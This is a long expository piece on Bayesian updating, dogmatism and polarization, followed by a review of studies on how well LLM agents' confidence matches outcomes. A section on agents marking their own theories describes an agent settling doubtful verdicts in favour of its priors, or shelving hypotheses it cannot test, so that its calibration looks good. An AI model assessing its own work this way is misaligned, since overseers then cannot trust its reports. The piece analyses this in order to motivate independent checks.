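To see how much damage this does, suppose the believer began at even odds. Each of the three facts is twice as probable if Sylvania is guilty, and each objection is twice as probable if it is innocent. The table shows the believer's confidence in Sylvania's guilt.

| Objections heard | Counting each fact once | Recounting the three facts each time |
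|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.992 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.998 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.9995 |

Four objections should leave the believer thinking that Sylvania is probably innocent. Instead, each one makes them more certain of its guilt, because they count the three facts again every time, multiplying the odds by eight before halving them. The believer is right that the evidence still favours guilt after one objection. But their confidence of 0.89 already took the three facts into account, so the objection has to lower it.

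### When the instrument may be at fault

The discussion so far has assumed that the quality of the contrary evidence is known. In practice, a hypothesis predicts an observation only with the help of other assumptions, such as that the instrument works and that nobody mislabelled the sample. The philosophers Pierre Duhem and W. V. O. Quine argued that a failed prediction therefore counts against the hypothesis and these assumptions together, and that logic alone doesn't determine which to give up. Probability theory can at least be used to work out how much confidence to lose in each.

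Suppose someone has 0.90 confidence in a hypothesis and checks it with a sensor. There is a 20% chance that the sensor is faulty, in which case its reading is a coin toss. A working sensor gives a contrary reading 5% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 95% of the time if it is false. The sensor gives a contrary reading, which could have happened in four ways:

| Hypothesis | Sensor | Probability of this case and a contrary reading | Share after the reading |
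|---|---|---|---|
| True | working | 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.036 | 17% |
| True | faulty | 0.90 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.090 | 42% |
| False | working | 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.076 | 36% |
| False | faulty | 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.010 | 5% |

Adding the first two rows gives a new confidence of about 0.59 in the hypothesis. The two rows with a faulty sensor add up to about 0.47, so the reading has more than doubled the probability of a fault. It is therefore reasonable to suspect a fault, but this only partly protects the belief. Its probability still falls by a third, though it would have fallen further, to 0.32, if the sensor certainly worked.

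A confidence of 0.90 has to fall after a contrary sensor reading, because a supporting reading from the same sensor would have raised it to 0.98. Someone who would accept that increase but stay at 0.90 after a contrary reading has an expected later confidence of about 0.96. This breaks the martingale property, which requires expected later confidence to equal current confidence. A person may disregard a contrary reading if they already know the sensor is broken, but then they have to disregard a supporting one too.

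A possible sensor fault also becomes a weaker reason to discount contrary readings as they repeat, if a faulty sensor gives random readings. After a second contrary reading, confidence in the hypothesis falls to 0.38 and the chance of a fault falls to 0.40. After a third, they fall to 0.24 and 0.27. A sensor that gives random readings would be unlikely to give the same one three times, so repetition suggests that the sensor works. But if a faulty sensor always gave the contrary reading, confidence would stay between 0.66 and 0.70 after each of the three readings, and it would be better to find another instrument than to keep checking this one.

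### Looking harder at unwelcome evidence

In 1979 the psychologists Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and one suggesting that it doesn't. Both groups became more confident of their original views. Kelly points out in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* that people in such experiments typically pay more attention to contrary evidence than to supporting evidence, and that many of the flaws they find in the contrary evidence are real.

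Kelly tells two versions of a story in which Cebes is confident that humans have no immortal souls, and Socrates gives him an argument that they do. In the first, Cebes reasons that the argument must contain a flaw because its conclusion is false. In the second, his confidence makes him study the argument unusually closely, and he finds an equivocation he would otherwise have missed. His prior belief leads him to reject the argument in both versions, but in the second he also has a reason that someone without that belief could use.

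Contrary evidence also makes people look harder for other explanations. If a state with executions has fewer murders than its neighbour, a supporter of the death penalty tends to accept deterrence as the cause, while an opponent may think of a different one. The figures then support deterrence less strongly for the opponent, because the strength of evidence for a hypothesis depends partly on which plausible alternatives a person knows of. Kelly therefore holds that both can be reasonable while they are unaware of this pattern. But each has found more flaws in the evidence against their own view, and more alternative explanations for it. Once they learn this about their own reasoning (philosophers call such information higher-order evidence), they should become less confident of the views the pattern has favoured.

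Kelly is stricter than Lord, Ross and Lepper, who thought it acceptable to give a study less weight merely because it conflicts with a well-supported opinion. Suppose two equally reliable authorities disagree. If you believe the first one you ask and then discount the other for contradicting it, your conclusion depends on which one you asked first. The order in which evidence arrives shouldn't affect what it supports.

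Jern and colleagues show that two people can disagree more after seeing the same evidence without breaking any rule of probability. This requires a third factor that affects what the evidence means. In their model of the death-penalty experiment, that factor is the consensus among experts. A study finds the truth 90% of the time if the consensus is correct, but only 50% of the time if it is wrong, because researchers are biased. Alice is 80% confident that the death penalty deters crime and 80% confident that the experts think it doesn't. Bob is equally confident of the opposite on both points.

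A study that finds no deterrence lowers Alice's confidence from 0.80 to 0.67, and a second study that finds deterrence then raises it to 0.88. If the studies come in the other order, her confidence rises to 0.93 and then falls to 0.88. Bob ends at 0.12 either way. Mixed results are more likely when the consensus is wrong, and each of them thinks that a mistaken consensus would mean they were right. Alice isn't dismissing the contrary study, because it lowers her confidence in either order.

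Jern and colleagues claim only that the results of the 1979 experiment can't rule out that people reasoned this way. When they generated the probabilities in such models at random, two people's beliefs moved apart in roughly 5% to 12% of cases. They also tested 417 people on a made-up medical diagnosis with two conflicting test results. Participants first chose which test was more likely to be right. When the prior odds gave them a good reason to become more certain, 43% did so, compared with 22% in the control version. This suggests that people are somewhat sensitive to whether discounting makes sense, though many still get it wrong. Jern and colleagues also warn against ignoring a doubtful result entirely, since it might be accurate.

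Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization* that such models still require your current opinion to match your estimate of your future rational opinion, so Alice can't know beforehand that reading more studies will strengthen her view. Dorst thinks real people often can predict this and may still be rational, which means rejecting that requirement, a standard Bayesian rule. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* defends the rule. The dispute is unresolved, but it doesn't justify counting old evidence again or doubting an instrument only when its readings are unwelcome.

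### "It's true, so the evidence must be misleading"

Saul Kripke devised a puzzle that seems to justify disregarding evidence entirely, not just discounting it. Gilbert Harman first published it in 1973, and *Dogmatism and dogmatism* (2022) quotes Harman's version. According to the argument, if I know that something is true, any evidence against it is misleading, because it is evidence against a truth. I should disregard evidence that I know is misleading. It seems to follow that once I know something, I can disregard all future evidence against it.

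Harman replies that getting evidence against a claim can change what I know. Before the evidence arrives, I may know the claim, and so know that any such evidence would be misleading. Afterwards I may no longer know the claim, and then I have no grounds for calling the evidence misleading.

The sensor example shows the same thing in numbers. Before the reading arrives, the statement "either the reading won't be contrary or it will be misleading" has a probability of 0.91, mostly because there is a 0.79 chance that the reading won't be contrary. A contrary reading rules out that possibility, and the probability that the reading is misleading is then just the new probability of the hypothesis, 0.59. The dogmatist keeps using 0.91 after the contrary reading, when it no longer applies.

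Kelly allows some exceptions. Zeno's contemporaries could reasonably reject his arguments that motion is impossible, even if none of them could find the mistake. They were so sure that things move, and so limited in their ability to check subtle arguments, that a hidden flaw was by far the better explanation. Few other beliefs are secure enough to justify rejecting an argument this way.

### Coherent and still wrong

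A person is coherent if their probabilities obey the rules of probability theory. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid proved that a coherent Bayesian forecaster expects to be well calibrated. As with the martingale property, this follows from averaging over the forecaster's own probabilities. Under those probabilities, the expected gap between each forecast and its outcome is zero, so the gaps should cancel over a long run.

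Dawid saw "destructive implications" for the theory of coherence in the fact that a coherent forecaster has to be practically certain of ending up calibrated, no matter how often real forecasters turn out not to be. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that no choice of starting probabilities can guarantee calibration.

The philosopher Belot explains the difficulty by treating nature as an adversary. Take any forecasting method, and suppose that it stays dry whenever the method gives rain a chance of at least 50% and rains whenever the chance is lower. The forecasts are then badly miscalibrated. This doesn't contradict Dawid's theorem, because the forecaster gave such a sequence a probability of zero. Oakes's result means that coherence alone can't secure calibration, but it is no reason to expect coherent forecasters to do badly, because real weather doesn't respond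 to forecasts.

The same gap appears in the sensor example. Suppose a more suspicious person puts the chance of a fault at 80% instead of 20%. One contrary reading lowers their confidence only from 0.90 to 0.86. Three in a row lower it to 0.77, compared with 0.24 for the person who assumed 20%. Both have followed Bayes' theorem exactly and satisfy the martingale property. How often such sensors actually fail determines which of them has discounted the readings by the right amount.

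## How well do agents' confidence figures match the facts?

An agent can follow Bayes' theorem exactly and still be badly calibrated, so we have to compare its confidence figures with what happened. Most researchers have done this only for an agent's prediction that it will succeed at its task, because a test or answer key can show whether it did. The agents were usually overconfident, often by a wide margin. How well their figures separated successes from failures varied much more.

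### Coding agents judging their own work

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark that requires changes to about four files per task on average. Automated tests check whether the result works. A second copy of the same model estimated the probability of success before the attempt, during it, and after seeing the finished patch (the proposed code change). In a variant of the last step, the researchers prompted the second copy to look for bugs first. The second copy could read the code but couldn't run it.

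| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the attempt | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after seeing the patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the attempt | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after seeing the patch | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
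| Brier score after looking for bugs | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Brier score of a constant estimate | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

The last row uses the model's true success rate as the estimate for every task, such as 35% for GPT-5.2-Codex. This constant estimate beats even the estimates made after looking for bugs, which had the best Brier scores of the three. The comparison is a little unfair, since a model doesn't know its success rate in advance, but a modest track record would be enough to estimate it.

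Seeing the patch didn't help the models tell good attempts from bad ones, and may have made them slightly worse at it. In one task, a model estimated a 45% chance of success before the attempt because it doubted the agent would know the exact name of a browser setting. After reading a plausible-looking patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. With 100 tasks, none of the differences in AUROC before and after seeing the patch is statistically significant.

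Looking for bugs lowered all the estimates. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell about equally for working and failing patches, so the search didn't help distinguish the two. The other two models' estimates fell more for failing patches, as they should after a useful review, but these differences could be due to chance.

Doubts during the attempt were no more informative. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its true success rate. The estimate fell slightly more on attempts that succeeded than on those that failed. All three models now have successors, whose errors may be larger or smaller.

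### Overconfidence late in a run

Lin and colleagues asked agents to forecast their final success at every step, so their results show how the error changes over a run. The tasks were HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several documents, and ALFWorld, a household game with a limit of 50 steps. The gaps in this table are the average forecast minus the share of runs that succeeded, so a positive gap means overconfidence.

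| Model and task | Runs | Success rate | Gap at early steps | Gap at late steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 300 | 66% | −0.10 | +0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 300 | 72% | +0.25 | +0.61 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 512 | 51% | −0.12 | +0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 416 | 32% | +0.30 | +0.83 |

All four agents were overconfident late in their runs, although the result for Gemini is based on only 13 late forecasts. Gemini did better than Qwen2.5-32B on HotpotQA but was worse calibrated, so a stronger model isn't necessarily better calibrated.

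A single calibration score can hide this pattern. Qwen2.5-32B had a moderate expected calibration error of 0.125 across all steps, because its underconfidence in early steps partly cancelled its overconfidence in late ones. When Lin and colleagues fitted one correction to all the steps, the overall error fell to 0.028, but the late overconfidence hardly changed.

Part of the problem is that successful runs in ALFWorld tend to finish early, while failing ones continue to the step limit. An agent still working at step 45 is therefore more likely to fail, but these agents didn't lower their forecasts nearly enough. A simple forecaster that used only the step number had an AUROC of 0.76 for the Qwen runs and 0.77 for the Llama runs, compared with 0.53 and 0.29 for the agents' own forecasts. Llama's value is well below 0.5, which means its forecasts tended to be higher in runs that went on to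 fail.

On HotpotQA, where Gemini's runs averaged fewer than three steps, the step number was useless for ranking the runs, and Gemini's forecasts ranked them better. So whether an agent's stated confidence adds information beyond the step number seems to depend on the task and the model.

ALFWorld includes a planner that can work out whether an action took the agent further from its goal. Qwen's first such mistake came about a third of the way through a run on average, and Llama's about a fifth of the way. At that step, Qwen's average confidence in its action was 0.86 and Llama's was 0.84. Only 10% of Qwen's runs and 8% of Llama's succeeded after such a mistake. The others often failed because undoing the damage used up the remaining steps. Yet averaged over all steps, both agents were underconfident about their individual actions, so an agent can underrate its single steps while being far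 too confident about the whole run.

### Do the figures at least rank cases correctly?

In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) tested three ways of prompting an agent for its confidence. In the first, the agent gives a figure at every step, which is then discarded. In the second, earlier figures and their explanations stay in the agent's history. In the third, the agent also assesses how unclear the user's request is. Matsnev tried each method with five models on five benchmarks, with 100 tasks for each combination.

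All three methods gave confidence figures that were higher than the actual success rates. With GPT-5.1, the expected calibration error ranged from 0.24 to 0.66. Matsnev concludes that the figures are useful for ranking cases but need correcting before anyone reads them as probabilities. For example, on WebShop, a simulated online shop, the first method's final-step figures ranked cases well, with an AUROC of 0.86, but had a calibration error of 0.48.

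The ranking isn't dependable either. On REAL, a set of simulated websites, the same method's AUROC was 0.42, slightly worse than guessing, while the second method reached 0.71.

A high AUROC can also come from something other than confidence. A run can be given a single figure by taking the geometric mean of the confidence at each step. For the first method on ALFWorld, this gave an AUROC of 0.91. Matsnev got 0.92 after replacing the agent's figures with random numbers, and 0.96 by scoring each run as one divided by its number of steps. The length of a run predicted failure, as in the experiments by Lin and colleagues, and the geometric mean mostly reflected that length.

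The third method asks for a separate ambiguity figure because low confidence can mean either that the task is hard and the agent should proceed carefully, or that the request is ambiguous and the agent should ask. Agents using this method were considerably better at asking for clarification when the request lacked details. They also completed slightly fewer tasks (27.0%, against 28.6% with the first method), and Matsnev suspects that the extra questions took up some of the models' reasoning.

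In a calibration test, a confidence figure and the outcome we compare it with have to concern the same statement. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) instructed fourteen models to report a confidence of 0 whenever they declined to answer a question. The typical model did so only 36% of the time. Many reported 1 instead, or figures such as 0.95, plausibly because they were confident that declining was right. If we scored those figures as confidence in an answer, a sensible refusal would count as an extreme error, so the paper calculates calibration only for real answers.

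### Answering without good evidence

An agent also reveals confidence by deciding that it has searched enough. Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, examined this in 28,493 runs by search agents on seven sets of questions. A language model judged whether the search results at each turn were clear and whether they were sufficient to answer the question. Its labels agreed fairly well with human experts' labels. Ideally, an agent would answer when its results are clear and sufficient, and otherwise keep searching.

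The untrained model, Qwen-2.5-7B, answered without ever having found supporting evidence 63% of the time. A few examples in the prompt reduced this to 51%, and the rate was 35% for agents trained to search by reinforcement learning. The trained agents had good reason to wait for evidence, since they were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence and 8.4% of the time without it. Shao and colleagues had removed questions that agents could answer without searching, so the agents probably didn't already know the answer in many of these cases.

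The trained agents made the opposite mistake more often, failing to answer despite good evidence 8.5% of the time, compared with 3.0% for the untrained model. A score that combines both kinds of error improved only from 0.329 to 0.309, so the apparent gain in judgement may largely be a general reluctance to answer.

### Correcting the figures afterwards

If an agent is overconfident in a regular way, we can learn the pattern from past cases and correct for it. Platt scaling, which John Platt introduced in 1999, does this with two numbers, *a* and *b*:

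$$p' = \sigma\!\left(a \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The formula converts the stated confidence *p* to log-odds, multiplies them by *a*, adds *b* and converts the result back to a probability. We choose *a* and *b* so that the corrected figures fit the known outcomes as well as possible.

The inflated agent in the earlier table of ten timeouts said 0.90 when it should have said 0.80, and 0.70 when it should have said 0.40. The best fit is *a* = 1.33 and *b* = −1.53. A confidence of 0.90 has log-odds of 2.20, and 1.33 × 2.20 − 1.53 is about 1.39, or a probability of 0.80. The same calculation turns 0.70 into 0.40. If the agent later says 0.80, a figure it hasn't used before, the formula gives 0.58. The correction removes the calibration error and lowers the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.20, but ten cases are far too few to make the fit reliable.

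The AUROC stays at 0.71, because the formula keeps the cases in the same order as long as *a* is positive. Platt scaling can therefore calibrate uninformative figures without making them more informative. Kaddour and colleagues used it to reduce the calibration error of GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates from 0.42 to 0.01, but those estimates had an AUROC of only 0.58, so the corrected ones are little help in predicting which patches work. Lin and colleagues applied a more flexible correction to Llama's forecasts on ALFWorld, which made the forecasts practically identical. The calibration error was then almost zero, but the AUROC was 0.50, the same as chance.

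To separate successes from failures better, we need more information than the stated figure. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, take it from the whole run with a method called Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC). Whenever a language model produces a word or part of a word, it assigns that piece of text a probability. HTC summarises these probabilities in 48 features of four kinds:

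- how they change from one step to the next
- how much they fluctuate within a step
- what they look like at the first and last steps
- the structure of the run, such as the number and length of its steps

It then predicts success with the same kind of formula as Platt scaling, except that it has 48 inputs:

$$C = \sigma(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{48}x_{48} + b)$$

Zhang and colleagues fit the weights to past runs with known outcomes. One version sets most weights to zero and keeps only the features that help. They chose a simple model because runs are expensive to collect. In their tests with 100 to 400 runs, neural networks had higher errors and much less stable results.

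The table compares an agent's stated confidence with this reduced version of HTC on three of the eight benchmarks. These are SimpleQA (factual questions), GPQA (difficult science questions) and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions were extremely hard for models when it was released).

| Benchmark | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, HTC | AUROC, stated | AUROC, HTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
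| SimpleQA | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| GPQA | 0.454 | 0.102 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| HLE | 0.656 | 0.031 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

On the first two benchmarks, HTC brought the confidence figures closer to actual success rates and better separated successful runs from failed ones. On HLE, it mostly learned to predict failure. The very low calibration error on HLE is also less precise than it looks, because success was decided by an AI judge that disagreed with human experts in 5% to 10% of the cases they checked.

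HTC needs data from similar tasks. A version trained on SimpleQA worked as well on HotpotQA as one trained on HotpotQA itself, but its calibration error on GPQA was 0.30. A version trained on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, had an error of 0.50 on HLE. A version trained on seven benchmarks together did better. On an eighth, GAIA, which tests planning and tool use, its error was 0.118, compared with 0.142 for a version trained on GAIA, although it was a little worse at separating successes from failures. HTC also needs word-by-word probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide, and it was tested only on finished runs.

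### A forecaster that writes down its beliefs

In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) studied BLF (Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster), an agent that answers yes-or-no questions about the future rather than judging its own success. BLF keeps a written belief state, which contains a probability, a rough confidence level, the main evidence for and against, and the questions still open. At each of up to ten steps, it runs a search or uses another tool, reads the result and revises the belief state. Murphy combines the forecasts from five independent runs.

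One question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, BLF started at 0.50 and fell to 0.05 after a first search, because attempts to rename places usually fail. It rose to 0.65 when it found that the US president had ordered the change and that Google Maps had adopted it, and stayed there through seven more steps of inconclusive searching. When it submitted its forecast, it lowered the figure to 0.28, reasoning that the site used fixed map images that people would have to redraw by hand. It had already come across signs of fixed images, but gave them weight only at the end. The site didn't make the change in time. In the other four runs, BLF overlooked the fixed images, and the average forecast was 0.57.

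Murphy tested BLF on 400 questions from the ForecastBench benchmark. Half came from prediction markets and similar sites, and the rest asked whether a published figure, such as a share price, would rise. The questions dated from October and November 2025, after the models' training data ended, and the search tool was limited to earlier pages. An audit still found later information in about 1.5% of the search results.

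The study reports a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better and always answering 0.50 scores 50. BLF, using Gemini 3.1 Pro as its model, scored 73.3. A simple baseline that repeated the market price, or the historical base rate where there was no market, scored 69.9. Cassi, the best rival that answered all 400 questions, scored 70.8. BLF clearly beat the baseline on questions about published figures, by 62.7 to 58.3. On market questions it scored 83.8 against 81.5, a difference that could be due to chance. BLF sees the market price before it answers these questions, so much of its accuracy on them comes from the crowd's forecast. The comparison covers the leading systems as of April 2026, and newer ones have appeared since.

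Murphy also removed parts of the system to see what they contributed. Without the written belief state, the score fell by 3.0 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 2.0 with the lighter Gemini 3 Flash. With GPT-5.4 it rose by 0.4, which could be due to chance. Deleting all history except the latest belief state and search result didn't clearly change the score.

Murphy also compared elicited with computed updates on 80 questions, giving several computed versions the same search results that BLF had seen. A model rated how typical each result would be if the answer were yes and if it were no, and Bayes' theorem was used to compute the update from those ratings. The best computed version scored 65.7, while BLF's elicited updates scored 70.4. To reach 65.7, that version had to count each result at only 35% of its estimated weight, probably because successive searches return overlapping information.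 When Murphy asked the model for the likelihood ratio directly, the answers were inflated and often pointed in the wrong direction. Models don't yet seem to estimate likelihoods well from pages of text.

Platt scaling did not clearly improve BLF with Gemini 3.1 Pro, though it helped a little in earlier trials with Kimi K2.5. Without any such correction, BLF's calibration error on the 80 questions was 0.083, far below the coding agents' errors. Judging events in the world may be easier for a model than judging its own work, and BLF can also use market prices.

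### When the agent marks its own theories

All of these studies use something other than the agent's own opinion to determine what was true. A working theory often has no known answer to check it against. Kaddour and colleagues point out that scientific tasks such as generating hypotheses have no clear ground truth. The agent may then both assign a theory's prior probability and judge whether the theory is right, as it does in the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol.

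To see how this affects a calibration test, suppose an agent writes down 100 hypotheses and assigns a confidence of 0.80 to half of them and 0.20 to the other half. Exactly half of each group is true, so the figures don't help distinguish true hypotheses from false ones. The table shows how the same figures score when the verdicts come from different sources.

| Source of the verdict | "True" among the 50 at 0.80 | "True" among the 50 at 0.20 | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
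|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The facts | 25 | 25 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| The agent, wrong in 30 cases, always in favour of its prior | 40 | 10 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| The agent, always agreeing with its prior | 50 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| An independent grader, wrong in 30 cases at random | 25 | 25 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

In the second row, the agent settles doubtful cases in favour of what it already thought. It accepts 15 false hypotheses that it expected to be true and rejects 15 true ones that it expected to be false. As a result, it appears perfectly calibrated. In the third row, it appears to separate true from false without a mistake and looks underconfident.

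An agent can end up in the third row even if it is honest and its arithmetic is correct. Suppose each of its tests is weak, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 for or against the hypothesis. A confidence of 0.80 then becomes 0.86 or 0.73, and a confidence of 0.20 becomes 0.27 or 0.14. If the agent calls a hypothesis true whenever its confidence is above one half, every verdict agrees with the prior, whatever the tests found. This is one possible reason for the perfect record of high priors in the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol.

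*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, finds that current agents lack a reliable and checkable way to withhold a conclusion when their evidence is too weak. It adds that reviewers can't yet judge from a system's publications how fragile its calibration is. An outside check has to make the verdict independent of the agent's confidence, and there are at least three ways to do that.

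We can score the agent's predictions about cases it hasn't seen like any other forecasts. The agent must record each prediction and its confidence before the result is available, and a measurement or test must settle whether the prediction was correct. But a correct prediction supports a theory only if rival theories predict something else. For API X, retrying after an hour is therefore a better test than retrying immediately, which would fail under either explanation.

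If a theory has no such test, an independent grader can judge the evidence without seeing the agent's confidence or its reasons. This helps even if the grader is no more accurate than the agent. In the last row of the table, the independent grader also makes 30 mistakes, but they don't follow the agent's priors, so they don't make worthless confidence figures look good.

Another language model may not be independent enough for this job. When Kaddour and colleagues asked their three models for estimates before the attempt, all three agreed in 87% of cases on whether the agent would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches an average estimate of 74% and Gemini's 51%. Gemini also rated GPT's patches above its own, and both models were overconfident about both sets, so favouritism towards their own work is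 not the main problem. Human experts should at least check a sample of an AI grader's verdicts, as they did in the studies by Zhang and colleagues and Shao and colleagues.

Another way to check an agent's confidence figures is to have it make predictions and wait for the outcomes. ForecastBench does this, fixing the question, the date and the source of the answer in advance. The method is slow, and it works only for theories that imply something about a particular date. It also fails if the agent can choose which of its hypotheses are scored. Of the 50 hypotheses at 0.80 in the table, 25 were false. If the agent shelved 19 of those as impossible to test further, 25 of the remaining 31 would be true, or 81%, and its figures would again look almost perfectly calibrated. The score therefore has to be reported with a count of every hypothesis the agent recorded, including the ones it never resolved.

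## Does an agent's confidence follow the evidence or its starting opinion?

Calibration tests compare an agent's confidence with what happened, so they don't show how the agent arrived at that confidence. To find out, researchers have to look at how its confidence changes. The results depend heavily on the setting. When older models reasoned without any new information, their confidence tended to move further towards the side it started on. Newer models that received experimental results instead revised their beliefs too much.

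### The Martingale Score

The main evidence for the drift comes from He and colleagues, who published it in December 2025. They had models reason about a question step by step, recorded the confidence *b* after each step, and fitted a straight line that predicts each change in confidence from the figure before it:

$$\Delta b = M \, b_{\text{before}} + c + \text{error}$$

The slope *M* is the Martingale Score. It is zero if the martingale property holds, and He and colleagues interpret a positive slope as belief entrenchment.

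With a slope of 0.1, a claim at 0.80 rises by 0.03 more per step than a claim at 0.50. If claims at 0.50 stay there on average, 0.80 becomes 0.83 and 0.20 becomes 0.17. These changes accumulate, so a claim that starts at 0.60 would reach 0.66 after five steps and 0.76 after ten, without any new information. With a slope of 0.037, it would reach only 0.64 after ten steps.

The questions were forecasts from the sites Metaculus and Polymarket, contested opinions from ChangeMyView (a forum where people invite arguments against their own views), and decisions about whether a machine-learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. The six models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, two from DeepSeek (R1 and V3) and two versions of Llama 4 (Maverick and Scout). Each ran with no system prompt, with a prompt that encouraged critical thinking, and with one that told it to argue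 only for its existing belief. In a second set of runs, the model debated a copy of itself. GPT-4o also served as the judge, reading the reasoning and assigning a probability after each step.

That makes 18 combinations of model and prompt in each area:

| Area | Average score, step-by-step reasoning | Positive scores, step-by-step reasoning | Positive scores, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.037 | 18 of 18 | 6 of 18 |
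| Paper review | 0.086 | 15 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Contested opinions | 0.103 | 18 of 18 | 17 of 18 |

With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 scores were positive, 48 of them significantly so. The average for paper review ignores the signs of the scores, and it falls to 0.057 if the three negative scores are counted as negative. Debate seems to have removed the drift in forecasting, since none of the 18 scores there differed significantly from zero. The critical-thinking prompt made little difference overall. DeepSeek R1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, drifted significantly less than the others.

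More drift was also associated with worse forecasts. Among the step-by-step forecasting runs, combinations with a score near zero had a Brier score slightly below 0.25, the score for always answering 0.50. At a score of 0.04, the forecasts were worse than that baseline. He et al. call this link causal, but a comparison between combinations can't establish that, even with controls for the model and the prompt. They found no such link in paper review, and suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy to serve as correct answers.

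### What else could produce a positive slope?

A positive slope can come from starting figures that are too close to 0.5. Suppose a model starts at 0.70 on claims of which 80% are true, and at 0.30 on claims of which 20% are true. Reasoning then moves these figures to 0.80 and 0.20. The slope is 0.5, but the model is now perfectly calibrated and its Brier score has improved from 0.17 to 0.16. The model violated the martingale property because the changes were predictable, but its reasoning corrected an error in the starting figures.

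The best evidence against this is that the combinations with the most drift forecast worst, which we wouldn't expect if reasoning were only correcting overly cautious figures. But where the answers were known, reasoning moved the figures slightly closer to the truth on average, so some of the drift may be correction. We can't check this for contested opinions, which had the highest scores, because they have no known answers.

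Measurement error matters too, and its effect depends on the kind of error. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, worked out what happens if each recorded figure contains independent random noise. A starting figure that is too high by chance makes the following change look too low, which pushes the slope down. For a perfectly rational reasoner, the expected slope is:

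$$M = \frac{-\sigma^2}{\mathrm{Var}(b) + \sigma^2}$$

Here Var(*b*) is the variance of the true figures and σ² is the variance of the noise. If the standard deviation is 0.20 for the true figures and 0.05 for the noise, the slope is −0.06. This kind of noise can't explain the positive scores. If it was present, the real drift was larger than He and colleagues measured.

The judge's errors may not have been independent, though, because GPT-4o received the whole chain of reasoning at once and filled in all the figures together. Its instructions were to use only the steps up to each point, but it could see where the reasoning ended. If each figure included a tenth of the change that followed it, a perfectly rational reasoner would score 0.09 when the changes vary as much as the figures themselves, and 0.02 when they vary half as much. So a slight hindsight effect could produce scores of the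 size reported, although nobody has shown that it did.

It's also unclear whether the figures represent the opinion of the model doing the reasoning or that of the judge. He and colleagues prompted the judge to give its own assessment as an independent observer, including a starting figure before it had read any reasoning. They checked the judge against three other language models and two people, and the correlations ranged from 0.72 to 0.88. This is good evidence that different readers respond to the reasoning in similar ways, but it doesn't show that the model doing the reasoning held those probabilities. Readers who can all see the ending could also share the same hindsight.

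The prompt that told models to argue only for their existing belief should have produced strong entrenchment, so it provides a check on the scores. In forecasting, it doubled the average step-by-step score from 0.031 to 0.062. But in paper review, all three negative scores came from this prompt. This may be because the model argued firmly for its own view while the judge had started from a different one.

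Finally, the models received no new evidence after they began reasoning. He and colleagues acknowledge this and leave evidence-seeking to future work. Their result therefore applies most directly to an agent thinking between two observations, and much less to an agent responding to an unexpected result from a tool.

### Newer models with incoming data

Akke and colleagues tested that situation with five later models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. Each model had to find the best combination of ingredients or components, such as the ligand, base and solvent for a chemical reaction. In each of ten rounds, it proposed a batch of experiments and received their results from existing datasets.

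After each round, a judge model read the agent's reasoning for that round and estimated the probability the agent assigned to each option being part of the best combination. Akke and colleagues also inferred the agent's beliefs from the experiments it chose. The two measures agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.76.

To remove the effect of noise, they replaced the ordinary slope with one that uses the figure from a round earlier:

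$$\tilde{M} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(b_{t+1} - b_t,\; b_{t-1})}{\mathrm{Cov}(b_t,\; b_{t-1})}$$

The error in the earlier figure is unrelated to the errors in the two later ones, so it averages out. For a simulated rational agent with noisy figures, the ordinary score was −0.035, which would wrongly suggest overreaction. The corrected score was 0.002, indistinguishable from zero.

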